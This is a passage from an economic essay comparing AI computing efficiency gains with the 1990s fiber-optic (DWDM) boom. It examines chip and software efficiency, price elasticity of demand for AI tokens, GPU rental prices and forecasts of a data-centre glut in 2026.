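This does not mean that algorithmic efficiency grew seven times as fast. Converting a lower loss into a saving in computation requires knowing how much computation the older methods would have needed to reach that loss, and laboratories usually keep such figures secret. Some of the fall in loss could come from larger training runs. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a stock of unused computation within a few months. Mowshowitz (2026) likewise finds in *OpenAI Shares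 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

Anthropic's figures, as reported by 机器之心, show a smaller acceleration. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The decline averaged 0.018 a year in the first period and 0.031 in the second, about 1.7 times as fast. From April 2026, when the best model had a loss of 0.250, it averaged 0.043 a year. The comparison mixes models of different sizes, but it suggests that much of OpenAI's sudden improvement was catching up.

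Loss is also a poor measure of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, below o3.

### How fast chips have improved

Hardware efficiency, the computation a chip delivers per dollar or per watt, has grown far more slowly than DWDM capacity did. The table compares Nvidia's specifications for two of its leading data center chips, released about four and a half years apart.

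| | A100 (2020) | B200 (about the start of 2025) | Growth | Growth per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 2,250 | 7.2-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 2.04 | 8 | 3.9-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Speed of links to nearby chips (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 1,800 | 3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Power (watts) | 400 | 1,000 | 2.5-fold | |

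Arithmetic per watt grew by about 26% a year. Arithmetic per dollar is harder to measure because large buyers negotiate their prices. The A100 sold for roughly $10,000 to $15,000, and in March 2024 Huang gave a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for the B200's generation. At those prices, arithmetic per dollar rose 1.8- to 3.6-fold, or 14% to 33% a year.

Lower precision can make the gain much larger. The B200 does 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, 11.5 times as many per watt as the A100 does at 16 bits. A company gets this gain only on work that tolerates 4-bit arithmetic, and it needs the new chip and suitable software.

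### The price of a fixed ability

The price of a given level of ability reflects all these improvements together. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. In July 2024 it released GPT-4o mini at $0.15 and $0.60. Ho and colleagues rate GPT-4o mini slightly higher, at 1.66 against GPT-4's 1.60. The price of roughly GPT-4's ability therefore fell 200-fold for input and 100-fold for output in 16 months, or about 53-fold and 32-fold a year.

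This is much faster than any of the efficiency estimates, and it probably overstates how fast costs fell. Claude 3 Opus, which Ho and colleagues rate at 1.67, came out only four months before GPT-4o mini and was priced at $15 for input and $75 for output. Efficiency did not improve 100-fold in those four months. Anthropic was selling a large model that was among the best available, while OpenAI had designed a small one to be cheap. Prices also include profit margins, and two models with the same average score can differ greatly on a particular task.

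A 200-fold fall in price combines the effects of smaller models, better training, new chips, better serving software and competition between sellers, so it does not mean that an installed chip can serve 200 times as many customers.

### A bit and a unit of ability

The capacity of DWDM equipment rose 320-fold in about five years, from late 1995 to January 2001, or 3.2-fold a year. Extending the AI estimates over five years gives the following totals.

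| Measure | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Requires new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the best DWDM equipment, late 1995 to January 2001 | 3.2-fold | 320-fold | |
| Training efficiency, Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 7,776-fold (range 1 to 312 million) | no |
| Public methods and text at small scale, Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 24-fold | no |
| Chip arithmetic per watt | 1.26-fold | 3.2-fold | yes |
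| Chip arithmetic per dollar | 1.14- to 1.33-fold | 1.9- to 4.2-fold | yes |

Chips' performance per watt grew about as much in five years as the capacity of DWDM equipment grew in one. Only the estimated growth rate for training efficiency exceeds the DWDM rate, and its range is so wide that the five-year total is not very informative.

Even if the sixfold rate is exactly right, the 7,776-fold gain in training efficiency differs in kind from the 320-fold gain in fiber capacity. A fiber with 320 times the capacity could carry 320 times as many bits, each as useful to a customer as before. A data center with 7,776 times the training efficiency could train 7,776 models as good as the one it trained five years earlier, but hardly anyone would want them because better models would be available.

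The same improvement looks much smaller when measured as the gain in ability from a fixed amount of computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 0.3 units of ability a year, or 1.5 units in five years. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units, so after five years the same data center would have models better than its old ones by about 1.4 times that gap.

The best models improved faster than this, by 0.55 units a year. If methods contributed 0.3, the other 0.25 had to come from more computation, about 4.5 times as much each year at a k of 0.168. A data center that could train ten of the best models one year could train only about two of the next year's best, so its capacity by this measure fell even though better methods made it six times as efficient.

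Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index of ability began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. But Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the most capable models may no longer need ever larger training runs. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay among the leaders without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run. If so, installed chips could train more leading models each year, which would make the comparison with DWDM closer.

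Some software progress mainly makes larger amounts of computation usable, rather than saving computation. Patel and Han argue that this was the main contribution of better model designs, since big training runs would otherwise become unstable or run out of memory. Such a design gives a company a reason to buy more chips, whereas DWDM let carriers avoid laying more fiber.

### Which owners get the gains

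Any carrier could buy DWDM equipment, so one manufacturer's advance raised the potential capacity of suitable fiber everywhere. New AI chips are also widely sold, although export rules and shortages exclude some buyers.

Laboratories keep many of their software gains to themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data.

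Methods do spread eventually. Patel and Han's 44-fold gain came entirely from published methods and text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that other developers could also obtain private methods through leaks or theft.

Total AI computing capacity grows less when laboratories keep their efficiency gains secret. If one laboratory owns a fifth of all AI chips and makes them ten times as productive, while the other owners make no progress, total capacity rises to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 = 2.8 times its old level. It would rise to ten times if every owner made the same gain.

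It does not protect the other owners, though. In this example, the leading laboratory alone could do twice the work that all the chips did before. If demand stayed the same, it could take every customer and leave the other chips idle. DWDM similarly reduced the value of competitors' dark cables.

### Training and everyday use

An added wavelength could carry telephone calls as easily as web pages, but an efficiency gain in AI can help training much more than everyday use, or the reverse. A company can even give up efficiency in one to gain it in the other.

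A model usually learns most from a fixed amount of training computation when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would train on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The same computation can instead train a 10-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. The smaller model will be somewhat less capable, but it needs only a tenth of the operations for each token it processes. If millions of people use it, this can save far more computation than its training used. It trains on 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times the usual best ratio, and Patel and Han say that leading models are trained at up to that ratio.

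A company that trains this way looks inefficient if one counts only the computation needed to reach a given ability. Conversely, better training text may reduce the computation needed to train a model without reducing the computation needed to run it. A sixfold gain in training efficiency therefore doesn't apply to all the chips a company owns, since many of them are running models for customers.

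Reasoning models shift the balance the other way. They generate many tokens of intermediate work before answering, so the company pays for part of their ability each time someone uses them. Epoch AI notes that the faster growth in ability coincided with heavier reinforcement learning, more computation for each answer and the arrival of reasoning tokens. If a model's price per token is a tenth of another's but it generates 50 times as many tokens, its answer costs five times as much. Neither the price per token nor the base model's loss accounts for the number of tokens in each answer.

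The same chips can usually handle both training and everyday use, so a company can move computation it saves in training to everyday use. Whether it can do so depends on how it has connected the chips and how much memory they have.

### Memory, networking and power

Carriers found that switches and local links limited how much of a fiber's capacity they could use. AI data centers have similar limits, because the parts of a chip improve at different rates.

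A site with 50 megawatts for its chips, not counting power for cooling and other equipment, can run 125,000 A100s or 50,000 B200s. Replacing the A100s with B200s multiplies the site's 16-bit arithmetic capacity by 2.9. But a chip that serves only a few users at a time spends most of its time reading parameters, so its speed depends on its memory, and the site's capacity for that work grows only 1.6-fold. If traffic between neighboring chips is the limit, as it can be when many chips train one model together, the gain is only 1.2-fold.

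Software can relieve some of these limits on chips a company already owns. Patel and Han mention FlashAttention, a program that rearranges a common calculation so that the chip moves less data to and from its main memory. Storing parameters in fewer bits also reduces this data movement. Processing more users' requests together makes better use of the arithmetic circuits, but each user may wait longer for a reply, and long conversations can fill the memory before the group is large enough.

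Power limits hardware upgrades more than software improvements. A B200 draws 2.5 times as much power as an A100, so replacing every A100 at a 50-megawatt site with a B200 would require 125 megawatts. Without more power, the site can run only two-fifths as many chips. A better training method needs no extra power, and if it cuts the computation for a model to one-sixth, the site can train six such models with the electricity that one used to take.

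## Would demand absorb the extra AI computing capacity?

If a better method lets a data center do six times as much work with the same chips and electricity, the owner has to sell six times as much work or leave chips idle. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity customers buy for each one percent fall in price.

### How much hardware customers would need

Suppose efficiency rises by a factor g, so each unit of AI service needs only 1/g as much hardware. If sellers pass on the whole saving, the price also falls to 1/g of its old level. With a constant elasticity e, customers then buy g^e times as much, and the hardware they need changes by:

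g^e ÷ g = g^(e−1)

Customers' spending changes by the same factor. Greater efficiency therefore raises demand for hardware only if the elasticity is above one. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, derive the same threshold for a competitive market in which price equals the cost of supply.

An owner who has already bought the chips may prefer to cut prices further and keep them all in use. To sell g times as much, owners together have to cut the price by a factor of g^(1/e), so the revenue from each chip is multiplied by g^(1−1/e). The table shows both results for a tenfold rise in efficiency.

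| Elasticity | Hardware needed if the price falls tenfold | Revenue per chip if every chip stays busy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 times | 0.10 times |
| 1 | no change | no change |
| 1.3 | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, either two-thirds of the hardware would sit idle, or the price would fall 100-fold and each chip would earn a tenth of what it did before.

Sellers can also keep part of the saving as profit. If efficiency rises tenfold but the price falls only fivefold, customers with a price elasticity of 1.3 buy 8.1 times as much computing and need 19% less hardware than before. If the price also fell tenfold, they would need twice as much hardware as before.

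Demand can grow for reasons other than price, and companies keep building. If demand at a constant price grows n-fold while construction multiplies the hardware b-fold, the share of capacity in use changes by:

n × g^(e−1) ÷ b

The next table shows the value of n that would keep capacity as full as before in a year when the amount of hardware doubles. It uses Patel and Han's estimate of the yearly gain in training efficiency and Ho and colleagues' higher one. Efficiency in everyday use may improve more or less than it does in training.

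| Efficiency gain in the year | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 2.8-fold | 2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 6-fold | 4.9-fold | 2-fold | 1.2-fold |

The formula leaves out delay. Customers may need years to redesign their work around a cheaper service, so the elasticity could be 0.5 in the first year and 1.3 in the long run. Demand would eventually fill the data centers, but perhaps too late for an owner with loan payments to make. Construction is also slow, so a company that orders a data center during a shortage may open it after the shortage ends.

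### Half the price and 50% more traffic

In March 2001, Newman, whose company sold switches to fiber carriers, used elasticity to argue that demand for bandwidth would keep growing. Newman wrote that people usually missed the effect of cost, and that if the price halved, traffic would rise "by more than 50%, for a net revenue increase".

If the price halves and traffic rises by 50%, revenue falls to 75% of its old level. Traffic has to more than double for revenue to grow. It is easy to think a 50% rise would offset a 50% price cut, because equal percentages nearly cancel when they are small. For example, a 1% fall in price and a 1% rise in quantity leave revenue almost unchanged.

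Traffic that grows by 50% when the price halves has an elasticity of about 0.58. At that elasticity, a tenfold fall in price would leave carriers with 38% of their revenue. Newman gave no evidence that demand would respond even that strongly, and JANET's traffic had risen by only 17% when the capacity of its transatlantic link doubled.

Bandwidth prices then fell by about 65% a year, according to Dreazen's 2002 article. A carrier's traffic would have had to grow 2.9-fold each year to keep its revenue steady. Internet traffic was doubling each year, so a carrier that matched both trends would have lost 30% of its revenue a year.

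### The DeepSeek sell-off

Investors faced the same question about AI in January 2025. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had released R1, which it described as equal to OpenAI's o1 and had reportedly built on a fraction of the budget. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%, erasing $589 billion of its market value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10%. The investors who sold feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips.

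Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, disagreed. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote that day, as Fortune (2025) reported. The economist William Stanley Jevons had argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use. As *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, summarizes his reasoning, these engines made coal power cheaper, so people used more of it. In the terms used above, Jevons claimed an elasticity greater than one.

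Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, made the same case in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted. He said computing obeyed a "gas law", meaning that the market for it expands when it becomes much cheaper, and concluded, "The markets are getting it wrong." Jack Grubman said much the same about bandwidth in 1998. Neither Nadella nor Gelsinger estimated the elasticity of demand.

Spending on AI hardware kept rising. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) reports Nvidia data center revenue of $75.2 billion in one quarter of 2026 and cites a forecast that worldwide chip sales would nearly double that year, to $1.51 trillion. Rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip took longer to change direction.

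| Date | Measure | Dollars per H100 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Silicon Data index | 3.06 |
| June 2025 | Silicon Data index | 2.36 |
| October 2025 | one-year contracts | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | one-year contracts | 2.35 |
| Mid-October 2026 | index of actual transactions | 2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | median advertised rate | 3.53 |

The first two figures come from Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, the contract prices from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and the last two from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The measures differ, as the gap between the two October 2026 figures shows, so only the changes within one measure are reliable. These are a 23% fall in the Silicon Data index and a 38% rise in contract prices. Some of the fall may have come before DeepSeek's release.

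In October 2025, H100 rents still seemed to support the investors who had sold, but a year later they supported Nadella. The later rise is strong evidence against a glut in 2026. The H100 was by then an old chip competing with much faster ones, so its rent should have been among the first to fall if computing had become plentiful.

Rising rents do not prove that cheaper AI caused the growth in demand. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) says that DeepSeek charged roughly a tenth of the usual price, and that this caused an explosion of demand by making new uses such as bulk document processing affordable. It does not separate customers drawn by low prices from those who came because the models had improved. Much of the later growth involved better reasoning models and agents, which might have drawn customers even at constant prices.

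### Estimates of the elasticity

The most careful estimates come from Demirer and colleagues, who used records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. Several companies often run the same open model there at different prices. Demirer and colleagues related each company's daily tokens to its price, using 32,539 observations, and made three estimates:

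- Comparing all models on the same date gave an elasticity of 0.55. This is too low, because better models cost more and also attract more use.
- Allowing for fixed differences between models raised the estimate to 1.08.
- Comparing companies that ran the same model on the same day, and allowing for lasting differences between those companies, gave 1.11.

The last estimate, 1.11, has a standard error of 0.22, so its 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 to 1.5. Even if it were exact, it would be a poor guide to total demand. When one company cuts its price, most of its new customers may come from a competitor running the same model, so the total number of tokens hardly changes. OpenRouter also routes some requests to cheaper companies automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller, probably too small for a Jevons effect in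 the short run. They say the response could be larger over several years, as companies decide where to use AI.

The other published figures are weaker evidence. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with 0.5% to 0.7% more use, which implies an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. Like the first estimate by Demirer and colleagues, this comparison mixes cheap, weak models with expensive, capable ones. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by the newsletter writer whoisnnamdi, found an elasticity of almost exactly one but described price competition as zero-sum. Within a given model, price explained only 18% of the variation in token volume.

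*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity of 1.42 as empirical support for the Jevons paradox. The figure comes from a simulation in which the price halves, so it reflects the model's assumptions and is not evidence about real customers.

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports on a sale that came closer to an experiment. Two OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, were sold at half price from July 27 to August 14, 2026. OpenAI also cut its own list prices on July 30, so for most of the sale Terra cost 60% less than before and Luna 90% less. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. These increases imply price elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1, and customers spent more on both models.

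Much of this was probably users switching from other models. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, while the share of other companies' models fell by 5.3 percentage points. Even if every added token had been new usage, the sale would have raised OpenRouter's total by only about 8%.

The models were also less than three weeks old when the sale began, so their use was likely to grow anyway. When the sale ended, both prices doubled, leaving only the cuts in list prices. Yet customers used 38% more Terra and Luna tokens a day over the next six days than during the sale. Simply comparing those two periods would suggest that people buy more AI when its price rises.

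The table shows how much depends on which figure one believes.

| Estimate | Elasticity | What it compares | Hardware needed after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | 0.05 to 0.07 | models of different quality | 0.11 to 0.12 times |
| Demirer and colleagues, first estimate | 0.55 | models of different quality | 0.35 times |
| Demirer and colleagues, third estimate | 1.11 | sellers of the same model | 1.3 times |
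| Luna sale | 1.1 | one model before and during a sale | 1.4 times |
| *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* | 1.42 | a simulation | 2.6 times |

None of these figures measures how total use responds when AI becomes cheaper everywhere. It is also unclear which price to use. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for GPT-4-level ability fell 1,000-fold in two years, while the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant through 2025. Many customers had moved to better models instead of paying less for the old ones.

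Sellers do not always pass on their savings either. OpenAI cut Luna's list price by 80% and credited efficiency work by another of its models, which had rewritten parts of the serving software, as Willison (2026) reports. But that same month, Anthropic released Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5, according to the investor Tunguz in *There’s not enough AI*. Fable 5 is more capable, so the same ability did not necessarily become more expensive, but customers who want the best model get no price cut.

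### Shortage and construction in 2026

Early in 2026, AI chips of every type were sold out for customers who wanted to rent them without a long contract, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. Customers who already had such chips refused to give them up even as prices rose. "Sold out" means only that the chips were rented, and some may have been idle because customers feared they could not get them back if they gave them up. Figures on how much the chips are used would settle this, but the companies that have those figures rarely publish them, as was also true in the fiber boom.

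Use was certainly growing fast. MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, cites figures from Google, whose services processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. That is a 330-fold rise, or a doubling every 87 days, even faster than the "100 days" that UUNET made famous. Google actually counted this traffic, but the same cautions apply, because the figures cover only one company and two dates cannot show whether growth had already slowed by the second year. Tokens are also a poor measure of computing, since small models need far less computing per token.

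Reasoning models and agents account for part of the growth. Reasoning models went from handling none of the tokens on OpenRouter to more than half, according to XAGI Labs' *OpenRouter's State of AI*, a summary of the marketplace's study. An agent can run for hours on one request, calling a model repeatedly. These uses raise demand at any given price, so they belong in n rather than in the elasticity.

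The economist Torsten Slok nevertheless called the growth "Jevons paradox in action". The June article that quoted him (Fortune, 2026) said that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, according to an index from the data company Silicon Data. But Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Tokenomics* describes Silicon Data's expenditure index as a measure of the price and mix of tokens. If this is the index Fortune cited, it does not directly measure total spending, and its doubling shows that customers were choosing more expensive models.

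Revenue is better evidence. If sellers pass on their savings, customers' spending grows at the same rate as the hardware they use, whatever the elasticity. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and MacCarthy cites an estimate that consumers' spending on AI more than tripled, to $40 billion. Both probably grew faster than the hardware. But Anthropic may have won some of its customers from competitors. OpenAI's finance chief said that its revenue from businesses rose by 32% from June to July, and Fortune (2026) notes that this growth seemed to come from a larger market share. Almost all of the growth came before OpenAI cut its prices on July 30, so it is not evidence about elasticity.

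Revenue does not pay for all the chips that AI laboratories use. Investors fund much of the laboratories' training and research in the hope of later sales, so a fall in share prices can reduce the demand for computing as well as the money to build more capacity.

Shares fell that autumn, and *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) puts the November losses at about $3 trillion. President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which raised the prospect of stricter rules for data centers. MacCarthy and Klaus note that AI shares had already dropped in October, after the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell by 17%.

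Gartner's comparison makes the investment look worse than it is, because it counts revenue only up to 2030, and a data center that opens that year can earn money for years afterward. How much of the return comes after 2030 depends on how long the chips stay useful. On the other hand, companies have to pay for electricity and staff out of their revenue before they recover any of their investment.

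Rental prices for AI chips did not follow share prices down. In the last week of November, the rental price of Nvidia's B200 rose by 4.7% and rents for the older H100 and H200 also rose, while rent for the newer B300 fell by 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rising rents and falling share prices can be consistent, because rents depend on how many chips customers can use now, while share prices depend on what those chips are expected to earn over many years.

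### Forecasts of a glut

MacCarthy accepts that AI data centers were scarce in late 2026 but expects companies to build more than customers need, as happened with railroads and fiber. The four largest builders, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, planned to invest about $750 billion in 2026, almost all of it in AI infrastructure. In June, Fortune (2026) had put the figure at more than $700 billion and reported fears that a burst bubble would leave a glut of computing capacity. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over ten years, largely under contracts it could not cancel.

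His forecast holds only if demand slows while construction continues. He and Klaus argue that existing models are good enough for nearly all ordinary business uses, so laboratories could use less computing for training. They also describe companies switching to cheaper models to control their bills, and Goldman Sachs barring non-engineers from advanced AI tools. These examples suggest that customers are using less computing for each task, but they are only anecdotes, whereas Anthropic's revenue has risen 15-fold. If customers have become more sensitive to price, as Citadel Securities also believes, they would buy more when prices fall, which would help absorb any surplus.

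MacCarthy cites Morgan Stanley forecasts of a growing shortage of data center capacity, with demand for 56 gigawatts against 51 gigawatts of new supply in 2027, and 86 against 68 in 2028. But a modest error in the forecasts could close the gap. If efficiency doubled by 2028 beyond what the bank assumed, the result would depend on the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 0.5, demand would fall from 86 gigawatts to 61, below the expected supply of 68, and older data centers would also have spare capacity. At an elasticity of 1.3, demand would rise to 106 gigawatts and the shortage would roughly double.

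Supply is uncertain too. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, makes the strongest case that the building boom is sound. SemiAnalysis expects more than 50 gigawatts of new data centers in 2027, roughly the world's total at the end of 2024. Forty well-advanced sites account for 24 gigawatts of this, and most had their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. The investor Brad Gerstner thought only about 25 gigawatts would open. If he is right, the shortage will last longer and a glut will come later, if at all.

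Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues base their confidence partly on contracts. Customers had signed nearly $1 trillion of non-cancellable leases in 2026, so these data centers have tenants before they open, whereas many carriers buried fiber without a customer for it. But a lease guarantees rent only while the tenant can pay, and several of the largest tenants are laboratories that depend on investors. Leases also shift the risk of a glut to the tenants, who must pay for idle chips if demand for AI is lower than expected.

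SemiAnalysis thinks that memory and processor chips could become scarcer than buildings in 2027 or 2028. Powered data centers might then stand partly empty while the chips in the others are fully booked. If buildings are late instead, companies will hold chips they cannot yet install. That would be more worrying than dark fiber in one respect, because stored chips lose value whenever Nvidia releases a faster one, and buried fiber keeps its value better.

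Delays of either kind can also make a shortage look more lasting than it is. Dave Vellante of SiliconANGLE argues that shortages of memory, power and finished sites slow the addition of new capacity, so it takes longer to find out whether companies have built too much. If several of these shortages end in the same year, capacity that companies ordered at different times could arrive together.

Efficiency could bring that moment forward, but forecasters disagree about how much of it to expect. In *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, Alderson doubts that AI will repeat the fiber glut. New equipment multiplied what old fiber could carry, he argues, whereas chips' performance per watt is improving more slowly than before. He is right about the chips but leaves out efficiency gains from software. He also describes demand growth during the fiber boom as linear, although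 Internet traffic doubled every year.

ORF America's *Brains Over Brawn* does account for software efficiency, and warns that some data centers could prove too large. It cites Google's GLaM model, which needed a third as much energy to train as GPT-3 and half as much computation to run. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and companies have since made far greater efficiency gains while building far more data centers. Further gains would leave those data centers empty only if customers increased their use less in response than they apparently did after earlier gains, or if the other sources of growth faded.
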